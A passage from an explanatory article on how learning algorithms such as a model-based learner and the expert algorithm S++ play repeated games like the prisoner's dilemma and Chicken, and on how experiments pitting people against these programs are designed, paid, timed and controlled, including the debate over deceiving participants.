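The value of a state is the higher of these two numbers. Since each value depends on the others, the program starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, and applies the formulas repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains that choosing the action with the highest final value in each state gives a best response to the partner's strategy. The learner has only an estimate of that strategy, so it computes a best response to the estimate.

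The chance of a random move in round t is 1/(10 + t/10). It starts at about 10% and falls to about 7% by round 50 and 5% by round 100.

### A partner that ignores the past

Suppose the counts show that the partner is equally likely to cooperate in all four states. The learner's present action then has no effect on what the partner will do later, so all four states have the same value and the future terms cancel. Subtracting the value of cooperating from the value of defecting leaves

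p + 0.20(1 − p) − 0.60p = 0.20 + 0.20p.

Defection is always better, by 0.20 if the partner never cooperates and by 0.40 if the partner always does. Neither a higher discount factor nor a more cooperative partner changes this. A person who cooperates unconditionally, hoping to encourage the learner to do the same, gives it the strongest incentive to defect.

### A partner that plays tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat copies the learner's last move, so the learner can influence what comes next. Suppose the learner has just cooperated, which means that its partner is about to cooperate. There are three patterns of play to compare:

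| Learner's play | Payoffs | Discounted total | Total when γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, ... | 0.60/(1 − γ) | 12.0 |
| Always defect | 1.00, 0.20, 0.20, ... | 1.00 + 0.20γ/(1 − γ) | 4.8 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 1.00, 0, 1.00, 0, ... | 1.00/(1 − γ²) | 10.3 |

The first two totals are the same as in the earlier calculation for the harsh trigger strategy, with γ in place of δ, so cooperating beats permanent defection when γ > 1/2. Cooperating beats alternation when 0.60(1 + γ) > 1.00, or γ > 2/3. Alternation is harder to beat because it earns the temptation payoff repeatedly, with one round as the sucker each time. The learner's discount factor of 0.95 is well above both thresholds.

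In this calculation, planning ahead changes the learner's choice from defection to cooperation. If value iteration starts from zero, its first pass counts only the current round and favours defection, as fictitious play does. That pass gives a value of 1.00 to having just cooperated and 0.20 to having just defected. On the second pass, cooperating again is worth 0.60 + 0.95 × 1.00 = 1.55, while defecting is worth 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 1.19. Cooperation stays ahead on every later pass.

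After a defection, the learner also does better by returning to cooperation. It gets nothing in the first round, while tit-for-tat is still punishing it, but its discounted total is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, compared with 4.0 if it continues to defect.

### Why it defects against its copy

The same program can therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against itself. When two copies meet, neither has any evidence that cooperation brings a reward. If each begins with the same estimate for every state, it defects, as it would against a partner that ignores the past. After that, almost all the evidence comes from rounds of mutual defection.

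Random moves do little to help. If a random move is equally likely to be either action, each copy will cooperate by chance about twice in the first 50 rounds. The other copy will usually respond by defecting, because its own estimates don't favour cooperating. The counts then correctly show that cooperating was not worthwhile. There is only about an 8% chance that both copies will cooperate at random in the same round during those 50 rounds, and even then each would have just one observation in favour of cooperating.

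Crandall uses Michael Littman and Peter Stone's distinction between leaders, which choose a strategy to make a particular reply the partner's best option, and followers, which look for the best reply. The model-based learner is a follower, so in self-play neither copy leads or holds out for a better arrangement. Neither copy's calculation allows for its effect on the other's estimates, so neither will accept lower payoffs to teach the other to cooperate.

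### Why it follows a firm partner

The results are much better with a leader. Crandall tested individual strategies against the model-based learner for 1,000 rounds and found at least one that eventually averaged 0.60, the payoff for mutual cooperation, in the prisoner's dilemma. Judged only by self-play, the learner would have seemed unable to cooperate.

Following a firm partner does not always benefit the learner. In Chicken, several strategies eventually earned close to 1.00 a round against it, so the learner must have yielded almost every time, earning only about 0.33. The same planning that leads it to accept a fair deal from tit-for-tat also leads it to accept a bad deal from a bully that never gives in.

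Learning may also take longer than calculated. A learner that has fallen into mutual defection with tit-for-tat must first cooperate by chance to see that its partner reciprocates. It may then need to cooperate by chance again to find out what follows mutual cooperation. Only about two random cooperations are expected in 50 rounds, so how much of a short match the learner spends cooperating could depend on luck.

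A longer memory would let the learner recognise more complicated strategies, but it would have fewer observations of each state to learn from. Crandall's BR2 uses the last two rounds as its state instead of one, which raises the number of states from four to 16 in the prisoner's dilemma and from nine to 81 in a game where each player has three actions. MBRL-2, an algorithm in the 2018 tournament, appears to be the same design. By average payoff, it came fourteenth in games of 100 rounds and fifth in both longer formats. The version with a one-round memory came sixth in games of 100 rounds, and sixth and tenth in the longer formats.

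Some learners of this general type have performance guarantees. One of them, Chakraborty and Stone's CMLeS, is very likely to end up playing almost optimally against any partner whose strategy depends on a limited number of past rounds, such as tit-for-tat. The guarantee does not cover partners who learn from the whole match, as people may well do.

Random moves are risky too. If the learner defects by accident against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 1.00 and 0 instead of 0.60 twice, a loss of only 0.20. But against the harsh trigger strategy, a single accident ends cooperation permanently. Even a learner that defected only through random moves would have about an 87% chance of doing so at least once within 50 rounds.

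Too much forgiveness causes the opposite problem. Suppose a person always cooperates after the learner cooperates, but leaves some defections unpunished. One defection gains the learner 0.40 immediately. If it then returns to cooperation, its expected discounted loss in the next round is 0.57 times the probability of punishment. That probability has to be at least 70% for steady cooperation to be the best reply. The learner has to estimate this probability from a handful of observations, so a person who happens to overlook two of its first five defections temporarily teaches it to defect.

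## How the expert algorithm S++ works

S++ starts with thirteen complete strategies and only has to learn which of them to follow, whereas the model-based learner has to build its strategy during the match. Computer scientists call this kind of program an expert algorithm and its strategies experts, even though some of them simply cooperate in every round.

Crandall introduced S++ in the 2014 paper on disappointment. Crandall and colleagues used a revised set of experts in their later matches with people, but the two versions choose among their experts in much the same way.

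### Finding possible deals

Before the first round, S++ works out what deals the players could make. It gives its own payoff a weight ω between 0 and 1, gives its partner's payoff the remaining weight, and looks for the outcome that maximises

ω × (own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (partner's payoff).

Crandall and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5. These are the weighted sums for three values of ω:

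| Outcome | Payoffs (S++, partner) | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 |
| Only S++ cooperates | 0, 5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three weights produce the deals (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). Mutual cooperation has the highest weighted sum for every ω between 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual defection never has the highest weighted sum, because mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff.

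S++ then adds deals in which the players alternate between two of these outcomes. Alternating between (0, 5) and (3, 3) gives average payoffs of (1.5, 4), alternating between (3, 3) and (5, 0) gives (4, 1.5), and alternating between (0, 5) and (5, 0) gives (2.5, 2.5). S++ leaves out longer cycles because partners would find them hard to recognise.

These deals are easy to read off a table with four cells, but the weighted sums become useful when each round consists of many moves, because a computer can still maximise them efficiently. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* applies the method to two players who share a limited electricity supply over a day. That game has 2,033 distinct situations, but the method still produces a short list of deals.

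S++ keeps five deals from its list. The first, (3, 3) in this game, is the closest to the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the worse-off player's gain. The next two, (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4), each give one player as much as possible while the other still gets at least its maximin value of 1. The last two are the deals whose payoffs differ most from the others, so that the five cover a wide range. That rule alone would select (0, 5) and (5, 0), but no threat could make a player keep to a deal that gives it 0 when it can get 1 by defecting.

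### The thirteen experts

S++ turns each of the five deals into two experts. One, a follower, plays its part of the deal in every round, whatever the partner does. The other, a trigger strategy, plays the same part, but if the partner departs from the deal, it punishes the partner by holding their payoff as low as it can until they have lost more than they gained by departing.

Suppose the deal is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 5 instead of 3. The trigger strategy then defects too, so the partner gets 1 a round if it keeps defecting. After one round of punishment, the partner has 6 in total, the same as if it had kept the deal. After a second round, it has 7 instead of 9, and the trigger strategy returns to cooperation. The harsh trigger strategy would defect forever, so a person who defects by mistake or out of curiosity loses much less against this version.

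The other three experts do not depend on a deal:

- **The preventative strategy**, called Bouncer, tries to keep the two players' payoffs as equal as possible, even if this lowers its own. It makes departures unprofitable in advance, which can work on partners that fail to connect a punishment with what they did earlier.
- **The maximin strategy** guarantees the maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma it always defects.
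- **The model-based learner** is the algorithm already described, used here as one option among thirteen.

Some of these would do badly alone. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, Bouncer had the second-highest average payoff of ten algorithms in a multi-move prisoner's dilemma but the lowest in the electricity game. An expert algorithm can include such specialists without much harm as long as it soon stops using them in games where they fail.

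### The selection rule

S++ keeps an aspiration level, written α, which is the average payoff it currently regards as good enough. Each expert also has a potential, the highest average payoff S++ can reasonably expect from following it. The algorithm repeats these steps until the match ends:

1. It calculates the potential of each expert.
2. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below α.
3. It chooses one of the remaining experts with a satisficing rule, a rule that settles for a good enough result and does not search for the best one.
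4. It follows that expert for m rounds and records the average payoff, R.
5. It updates the aspiration level: α ← λ^m α + (1 − λ^m)R.

The learning rate λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly α moves towards recent payoffs. Crandall sets it to 0.99, so α moves 1% of the way towards them each round.

In the 2014 version, a trigger strategy's potential is what S++ would earn if the partner accepted the deal. A follower's potential is what S++ would earn from the follower's deal if the partner appears to be offering it, and zero otherwise. This keeps S++ from going along with a deal that the partner has not proposed. The maximin strategy's potential is the maximin value, and the model-based learner's is the current expected payoff of its best reply.

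Crandall took the satisficing rule from an older algorithm called S; the "++" refers to the step that sets experts aside and to two overrides. S follows an expert until some pair of actions occurs for the second time, so m is the number of different pairs that have occurred. During steady cooperation m is 1, and when the players take turns it is 2. After updating α, S keeps the same expert with probability

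min(1, (R/α)^m)

and otherwise picks one at random. S++ restricts that pick to the experts it has not set aside. (One sentence in the paper gives the ratio as the chance of switching. This must be a slip, since S would then be less likely to switch after worse results.)

S++ is therefore certain to keep an expert that meets the aspiration level. It is likely to keep one that falls slightly short, but soon drops one that falls far short. If α is 2.8, an expert that earned 2.7 in a single round stays with probability 0.96. The probability is 0.36 if it earned only 1, and less than 0.02 if it averaged 1 over four rounds.

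The first override makes S++ follow the model-based learner whenever that expert is available and no other available expert has a higher average payoff. This corrects a weakness of S, which sometimes plays worse than the best reply to a partner whose actions don't depend on past rounds. The second override switches to the maximin strategy if total payoffs fall more than 100 below what the maximin value would have provided. In the 2014 prisoner's dilemma, where the maximin value is 0.20, a shortfall that large would take more than 500 rounds even if S++ earned nothing, so the second override has no effect in a match with a person.

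### An illustrative run

For illustration, suppose that S++ is playing the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, and has trigger strategies for deals worth 4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5 to it. Its aspiration level starts at 3, λ^m is 0.9, and its partner rejects every deal, so S++ gets an average payoff of 1 between updates. The first update lowers the aspiration level to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

| Updates | Aspiration level | Deals S++ will offer |
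|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4, 3 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 4, 3 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 4, 3, 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 4, 3, 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.18 | 4, 3, 2.5 |

The deal worth 1.5 becomes available only after 14 updates, so S++ becomes less demanding gradually when payoffs are low. If the partner starts to cooperate and payoffs improve, the aspiration level rises again and S++ stops offering the worst deals.

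At Crandall's setting of λ = 0.99 a round, λ^m takes between ten and eleven rounds to reach 0.9, so the five updates represent about 52 rounds, roughly the length of a match in the 2014 study. S++ could therefore earn 1 a round for the whole match without ever offering to accept 1.5. The delay could be even longer, because the example starts at 3, whereas S++ starts with the highest potential of any of its experts.

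### Bullying first, then loyalty

Because of this high start, S++ tries the most profitable deals first. In Chicken, its best deal is to stand firm while its partner yields, which earns it 1.00 a round. When two copies play each other, both stand firm and earn nothing. With λ at 0.99, an aspiration level of 1.00 takes 18 rounds of zero payoffs to fall below 0.84, the value of the fair deal. Even then, either copy may pick one of the greedier deals. This fits the observation by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that the copies first tried to bully each other and then learned to yield together, sometimes only after round 50.

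The opening can succeed with other partners. Crandall and colleagues found that S++ quickly learned to bully a model-based learner with a two-round memory. S, which lacks the step that sets experts aside, did not do so consistently. S presumably gave up too often for the partner to learn that yielding was its best option.

S++ loses more against a partner that never yields. It does eventually learn to give way, but at Crandall's setting an aspiration level of 1.00 needs at least 111 rounds to fall to 0.33, the most that S++ can earn against such a partner. A person who stood firm throughout a 50-round match might see S++ yield occasionally but would probably never see it yield consistently. Similarly, when Crandall added the same step to another expert algorithm, it did worse against a bully over the first 100 rounds.

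Once S++ reaches a fair deal, it tends to keep it because of its selection rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, S++ can offer the deal worth 3 only when its aspiration level is 3 or lower. If the partner accepts, S++ earns 3 a round, which meets its aspiration level, so it keeps the same expert with probability 1. Each update then moves the aspiration level towards 3 but never past it. Unless an override applies, S++ therefore stays with that expert as long as the partner keeps cooperating.

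Crandall and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean continuing to cooperate once both players have established cooperation. They found that after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, S#, the later version of S++ that sends messages, typically kept cooperating, while many people stopped. The people who stopped almost always earned less as a result.

### Why S++ learns faster than other expert algorithms

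Other expert algorithms have to try strategies to learn how good they are. EEE follows the expert with the best record most of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Exp3 gradually shifts its choices to limit regret. In Crandall's implementation, both follow an expert for four rounds at a time in a two-action game. The 2014 version of the expert set contains 12 experts for the prisoner's dilemma, so trying each one once takes 48 rounds, nearly a whole match with a person.

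Such sampling also confuses the partner. A player that offers a fair deal for four rounds, defects for four and then starts taking turns gives its partner no clear idea of its goal. S++ considers fewer experts early on, so its behaviour is more consistent and the partner is more likely to learn to accept an offer.

Crandall tested this explanation by adding the same filtering step and overrides to four algorithms, Exp3, UCB1, EEE and S, and running each with 12 kinds of partner in ten games. All four improved substantially. By round 1,000, each algorithm's average payoff per round was less than 0.05 below what its best single expert would have earned. The overrides accounted for little of the improvement in most cases, so the filtering seems to be the main cause.

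The choice of experts also affects performance. In the 2018 tournament, using simpler experts worsened the mean rank of S++ from 1.2 to 6.1 and that of Exp3 from 17.2 to 20.9. But Exp3 with the full set of experts still ranked far behind S++ with the simpler set.

*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* made a similar comparison in three games with several moves per round. S++ and Exp3 had the same experts, but S++ earned more over 500 rounds in all three games, for example 24.43 against 19.35 in the electricity game. Exp3 was still using its experts almost indiscriminately. During the first 50 rounds, though, counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker, earned the most in every game. It tended to reach short-sighted outcomes that were easy to establish, while the cooperative deals S++ was pursuing took longer. S++ is fast for a learning algorithm,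 but 50 rounds may still be too few for it to overtake a simpler method in a complicated game.

### What S++ has before the first round

Its designers gave S++ the idea of a deal, several standards for choosing deals, and a method of punishing partners who break them, so it does not discover cooperation by playing. They also gave it the full payoff table, including the partner's payoffs. During the match, it learns which strategy to follow, how large a payoff to expect, and how the partner tends to respond.

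S++ does learn, but in a narrow sense, since two copies with different partners can end up playing very differently. Two comparisons with Godfather, a strategy that never adapts, help show how much of its success in a short match comes from learning rather than preparation. Crandall compared eight algorithms in 50 random games with three actions per player. Godfather had the highest average payoff over the first 100 rounds, with S++ statistically indistinguishable from it, and S++ pulled ahead by round 1,000. But in the 2018 tournament's two-action games, S++ ranked first after 100 rounds and Godfather eleventh. Learning can therefore help within the length of a match with a person, but it does not always produce a measurable advantage over a well-chosen fixed strategy.

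Preparation also complicates the comparison with the model-based learner, which uses only its own payoffs and so has no information about its partner's payoffs or about which outcomes are fair. If S++ does better with people, part of the reason may be that it started with more information, so the result would be poor evidence that expert algorithms are better at learning.

S++ can tolerate errors in its information about the partner's payoffs. Crandall added random errors to each algorithm's estimates of the other player's payoffs, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Godfather's earnings fell substantially, while S++'s fell only a little, because it had other deals to try when the first one turned out to be wrong. This is encouraging for use outside the laboratory, where players aren't given a payoff table. But S++ still has to be given a rough estimate of the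 partner's payoffs.

Some built-in assumptions are unavoidable. Crandall gives the example of a partner that cooperates for 100 rounds, then cooperates forever if the other player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence and defects forever if they didn't. A player that knew the sequence could play it and then defect profitably for the rest of the game, but no algorithm could learn it in time. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that in some infinitely repeated games, no adaptive strategy can always match the average payoff of the best strategy for the partner it faces. The partner can keep increasing the time a player must stick to one strategy before its results become clear. A designer must therefore assume that certain partners are likely, as the designers of S++ did when they chose its experts.

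People also start with assumptions about which strategies will work. In the 2014 study, they saw the same payoff table as S++, with both players' payoffs, and had a lifetime of experience with promises, grudges and taking turns. Crandall and colleagues attribute human cooperation to intuition, cultural norms, emotions and evolved dispositions, none of which the participants had to learn during the match. If these people count as learners, it would be odd to exclude S++ because of its prepared strategies. However, each person played 16 matches and could apply lessons from one to the next, whereas S++ computes its experts from the description of the game and learns about each partner from scratch.

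### Later algorithms

S#, the direct successor to S++, uses the same experts and selection rule, but it can also send messages and use its partner's messages to narrow its choice of expert.

Pedersen and Crandall (2023) argue that the usual algorithms for choosing among ready-made behaviours assume an unchanging environment, concentrate on long-run results, and ignore all information except payoffs. Their alternative, AlegAATr, tracks whether the assumptions behind each behaviour hold. The designer identifies those assumptions and writes small programs that check them regularly. For example, a trigger strategy assumes that the partner will respond to punishment. If this assumption is wrong, S++ detects the problem mainly through a long run of poor payoffs, which is a serious drawback when the whole match lasts 50 rounds. A direct check could reveal the problem sooner, if the designer thought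 of the right assumption to check.

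## Setting up matches between people and algorithms

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran their matches on desktop computers, with participants arriving in groups of about six. Each person played all four games and met four kinds of partner: another participant, S++, the model-based learner and a program similar to tit-for-tat. The screen showed both players' payoffs. In each round, participants clicked a button to choose an action, then saw their partner's choice and what each of them had earned. Participants earned between $5 and $15, in proportion to their payoffs.

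Most of these choices have a reasonable alternative, and two later experiments on the prisoner's dilemma were set up differently. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, had online workers play one long game with either S++ or a person, and gave about half of them false information about which it was. *Playing Against the Machine* used several short games and correctly told all players whether their opponent was a person or a machine.

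| | 2014 study | 2019 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 58, nearly all graduate students and postdocs | 698 online workers | 234, recruited through two UK university laboratories |
| **Games per person** | Four different games | One prisoner's dilemma | Seven prisoner's dilemmas |
| **Rounds per game** | 50 to 57 | At least 50 | 5 on average |
| **Partner's identity** | Hidden | Stated, truly or falsely | Stated truly |

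The programs also differed in control and realism. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, advise researchers to decide whether they need tight control over an algorithm or one that resembles what people meet outside the laboratory. S++ offers control because its rules are known exactly. GPT-5.2 is a commercial product, so results with it are closer to everyday use, but the researchers could only fix its version and settings and estimate its strategy from its play.

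### One long game or several short ones

A participant willing to play 100 rounds can play two games of 50 rounds or twenty games of five. Long games suit algorithms that learn during the match. At Crandall's setting, S++ moves its aspiration level only about 5% of the way towards recent payoffs in five rounds, so a five-round game would end before it had learned much about its partner. Five rounds can be enough for GPT-5.2 because it was trained before the match.

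A series of short games gives people more practice at starting afresh than a single long game does. Experience changes how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and researchers can look for this change by comparing the first supergame in a series with the last. In a single long game, people learn about the payoff table and their partner at the same time, so it is hard to tell which kind of learning changed their behaviour. As a compromise, researchers could let people play a few short practice games before the long match.

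### An unknown end or an announced chance of continuing

A known last round encourages defection in practice as well as in theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ended some games at random and others after a known number of rounds, and found less opportunistic behaviour when the end was random. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues avoided a known last round by keeping the length secret. Economists usually announce the probability δ that the game will continue after each round, and end it at random.

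Announcing δ gives every participant the same information about how long the game may last, so researchers can calculate whether an equilibrium supports cooperation. If the length is secret, each participant makes a private guess about it. These guesses may also improve during the session, since someone who has played several games of just over 50 rounds can anticipate when the next one will end. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report only the first 50 rounds, which removes some end-game play, but a participant who expected the game to stop at round 50 could have started defecting before then.

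Random endings make game lengths vary widely. With a continuation probability δ of 0.98, an average of 50 rounds, about 18% of games would end within ten rounds and about 13% would continue past round 100. A researcher studying how an algorithm learns over 50 rounds would lose many matches early and tire some participants with long ones. *Playing Against the Machine* dealt with part of this problem by drawing the lengths in advance and using the same sequence in every session, so that no treatment could get longer games than another by luck.

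Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared ordinary random endings with three hybrid methods that separate the discount factor from the expected number of rounds. In one, participants play a fixed number of rounds, with payoffs multiplied by the discount factor each round, and after that the match can end at random. With a factor of 0.80, the tenth round would pay 13% as much as the first and the fiftieth almost nothing, so this would be useless for a long match. With a factor of 0.98, the fiftieth round would still pay 37% as much as the first. The 2014 study could have used this method to guarantee 50 rounds and tell participants exactly how much future rounds were worth, although the instructions would have been harder to follow.

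### Students or online workers

Students in a laboratory can ask questions and see other people taking part, which makes it easier to believe that their partner is human. But graduate students and postdocs are probably quicker than most people at reading a payoff table, so they may set an unusually high benchmark in a complicated game such as Chaos.

Online platforms offer larger and more varied samples, but people can leave partway through a long game. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving, 90% of matches with a program will finish, compared with 81% of matches between two people. The human pairs that finish may also be the ones that were getting on well, which would make people look better at cooperating than they are.

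### Who meets whom

In the 2014 study, the same people played with both humans and programs, so differences between individuals affected the comparison less than they would have with separate groups. However, one match can affect the next. Someone whom S++ has just bullied in Chicken may be warier of the next partner, who could be human. The researchers varied the order of games and partners, which helps to spread such effects but does not remove them. The 2019 and 2026 studies avoided this problem by giving each person only one kind of partner, but this approach needs more people.

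Experimenters can also change partners between games. If a pair stays together, a grudge from the first game may affect how they play the second. Rematching people within a small group can still let behaviour spread, because a player exploited in one game may retaliate against someone else, who later meets the original exploiter. Dal Bó used large sessions so that people could gain experience without this contagion. Preventing carryover is simpler with a program. *Playing Against the Machine* reset the chatbot before every supergame, so it had no memory of earlier ones.

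Researchers must also assign the two roles in an asymmetric game. In the 2014 study, people always played column against a program. The fair benchmark for a program in Chaos is therefore a person playing row against another person.

### Payment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues paid participants based on their results across all the games. Everyone played at least 200 rounds, so the maximum payment of $15 came to at most 7.5 cents a round. A single defection could therefore gain a participant only a few cents.

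*Playing Against the Machine* paid participants for one supergame drawn at random, at £0.08 a point, plus a £5 fee. Defecting against a cooperating partner gained seven points, or 56 pence if that game was drawn. Paying for one game allows higher stakes per game on the same budget, and participants who have already done well still have a reason to try in the remaining games. But each game has only one chance in seven of counting, so the same defection is worth eight pence on average. If participants play a single long game, there is no choice of which games to pay for, and paying for every round is the natural rule because it preserves the trade-off between gaining now and keeping a cooperative partner.

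### Instructions, comprehension tests and preregistration

Small changes in wording can alter how people play. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026), a critical review of the rules of experimental economics, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated more when researchers called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game". In another experiment, people were more trusting when the instructions called the other player a "partner" rather than an "opponent". An experiment that uses a friendlier word for humans than for machines would mix the effect of the word with the effect of playing a human or a machine.

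People may also cooperate because they misunderstand the game. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019; published in a journal in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*) reviewed 90 economic experiments with computer players. Some used public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. When the computers' contributions did not respond to people's own, reciprocating served no purpose and people had little reason to be generous. They still contributed about half as much as they did with other people, which suggests that confusion explains roughly half of ordinary contributions.

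*Playing Against the Machine* required participants to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they started. The quiz covered the payoffs, the number of supergames, the chance of continuing and the payment rule. Such a quiz makes deliberate cooperation easier to measure, though it can also make people think harder about the payoffs than they otherwise would. The 2014 protocol mentions no such quiz, so some people in that study may have failed to cooperate because they didn't understand the game, especially in Chaos.

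Preregistration means publishing the plan for an experiment and its analysis before collecting the data. It is particularly useful here because researchers can choose which results to report from several games, several partners, and averages over the whole match or only its final rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, for example, originally included the program similar to tit-for-tat as a control but left out its results because they were considering only learning algorithms. That is a reasonable explanation, but a preregistered plan would have shown whether they decided this before seeing the data. *Playing Against the Machine* was preregistered.

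### How timing reveals a machine

A simple program can choose in milliseconds, while a person usually takes a few seconds, and often longer after a surprise. The result appears only after both players have chosen, so a fast participant will sometimes wait for a human partner but never for a program that answers immediately. Many people would notice this difference over 50 rounds.

The program can wait for a time drawn at random from recorded human decision times, but a random delay will not reproduce a person's hesitation after an unexpected defection. Showing results at fixed intervals, whoever the partner is, is safer, although it slows the session down and puts pressure on slow players. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report taking care to hide partners' identities but do not explain how they handled timing. They could have checked by asking participants at the end to guess which partners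 were human. If the guesses were no better than chance, the disguise had probably worked.

Large language models, by contrast, can be slow. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people who could chat before every round had 120 seconds with the chatbot but 40 seconds with another person, to allow for delays in the chatbot's replies. Participants already knew which kind of partner they had, so the delay did not reveal it. But the longer window may also have given them more time to think, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in behaviour entirely to the partner.

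### The dispute over deception

Researchers can conceal a partner's identity without lying by telling participants that each partner may be a person or a program. The published 2014 protocol does not make clear whether participants received this warning. The 2019 study deceived participants, telling 180 people that their human partner was a bot and 160 people that S++ was human.

Experimental economists generally reject such false statements. Gneezy notes that the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that use deception, and March excluded deceptive experiments from his review. Economists are more divided about withholding information. Gneezy cites a survey in which many weighed the importance of the research against the harm. The respondents considered the undisclosed use of actors or scripted computers the most deceptive of seven practices.

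Besides the ethical objection to lying, economists worry that deception weakens their control over an experiment. Participants who suspect a trick may not respond to the situation as described, and their suspicion can carry over to other researchers' experiments. The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment Gneezy describes, people who had been deceived were less likely to return to the laboratory, and many of those who did return behaved differently. But he also cites a review that found little evidence of damage to the reputation of other experiments.

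Psychologists more often accept deception, but the American Psychological Association allows it only if no effective honest alternative is feasible, and requires researchers to explain it afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. These rules protect the individual participant but can make the wider problem worse. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, points out that many online workers spend their days taking part in studies, so they may repeatedly learn that researchers have misled them.

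The 2019 researchers had a scientific reason to lie to participants about whether their partner was a bot or a human. If participants always know which one they are playing, a difference in cooperation between those who play S++ and those who play a human could come from the partner's behaviour or from the label. Combining both kinds of partner with both labels separates the two effects.

Some honest designs can do part of the same job:

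- **Announcing a mixture.** Researchers can tell participants the chance that their partner is a computer. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller that March describes, participants knew there was a 50% chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat.
- **Paying for only one of two partners.** Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson told participants that they would play both a real and a simulated partner, and that only the game with the real one would count for payment.
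- **Copying human play.** A program that people know to be a program can reproduce choices that humans made in earlier sessions. The label then changes while the behaviour stays much the same.

Copying human play is difficult in a repeated game because a recording cannot respond to the new player's moves. The program would need a model of how people react, and errors in that model would make it play differently from a person. Telling players that their partner may be a person or a program is easier, but it cannot show how they treat a partner they are certain is human.

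Gneezy suggests a compromise: laboratories would keep the strict ban, while online experiments could use some misleading omissions but no outright lies. The false labels of 2019 would break even the looser rule. The economists' concern about control seems especially strong for this kind of research, because the experiment tries to change what people believe about their partner. If many participants doubt the label, the groups will differ less in their beliefs than the researchers assume, and the study will probably underestimate the label's effect.

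### What "real time" means

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say they are testing whether algorithms can interact with people "in real time". This refers to the number of rounds an algorithm needs to adapt, since neither player gains anything by choosing sooner within a round. An algorithm that took ten seconds to make each choice would still be fast in this sense if it learned to cooperate within 30 rounds.

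In other settings, how quickly a player responds in real time affects the outcome. March describes experiments with continuous double auctions, markets in which buyers and sellers can make or accept offers at any moment. A program that reacts sooner can take a good offer before a person has finished reading it. Conversation and physical teamwork also depend on timing, since a late reply or movement may be useless even if it is otherwise correct. Success in 50 rounds of Chicken is not evidence that an algorithm could handle these situations. Even within repeated games, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that building algorithms that learn quickly enough to compete with people is an open problem in large games with many situations and shared gains.

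### Why the human control must play under the same conditions

A program's score with people can only be judged against the scores of pairs of people who play under the same conditions, because human play varies so much with the circumstances. For example, an average of 0.45 a round with people in the 2014 prisoner's dilemma would be impressive if pairs of people averaged 0.35, but disappointing if they averaged 0.55.

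March reviewed 90 experiments, 54 of which compared play with and without computer players. Such comparisons were uncommon among experiments with adaptive programs, the group most relevant to learning algorithms. Many of those experiments were designed to test how people respond to a particular strategy, so they did not need a human control. But without one, they cannot show whether a program deals with people as well as another person would.

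The conditions include what people believe about who else is playing. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, people cooperated more when there was a 50% chance of meeting the tit-for-tat computer than when everyone was human. The human pairs in the 2014 study played in sessions where most kinds of partner were programs. These pairs are the right control for a program whose identity is hidden, but they may not show how the same people would have played if they had known their partner was human.

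*Playing Against the Machine* shows how easily a control can end up with different participants from the main experiment. The researchers ran the treatments with chatbot conversation at Lancaster until they ran out of participants, then ran the human pairs and the chatbot treatment without conversation at Birmingham. They expected no effect because both laboratories recruit similar undergraduates and used the same procedures. That is plausible, but the comparison between human and AI partners now also includes any difference between the two groups of students, and so does the comparison between chatting and not chatting with the AI. Repeating one treatment at both sites would have shown how large that difference was.

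A control from another study is weaker still. The 2026 experiment copied its payoffs and its δ of 0.80 from an earlier study of human pairs, but in that study each player saw the other's action through a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Over five rounds, a player had about a 41% chance of receiving at least one false signal and might punish a partner who had cooperated. The 2026 study therefore compares the effects of communication in the two experiments, not the levels of cooperation. It also relied on earlier research for the effect of conversation between people and did not include human pairs who played without conversation, so it can measure how much conversation helps with an AI, but not whether it helps more or less than with a person.

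## Scoring the matches: people, S++ and the model-based learner

Each match produces a record of 50 or so pairs of actions, which researchers reduce to a few numbers to compare the players. Which player comes out ahead can depend on the measure they choose. This choice explains much of the apparent conflict between the 2014 and 2018 conclusions about S++, and both conclusions are less certain than they appear because they rest on a small number of matches.

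### The measures

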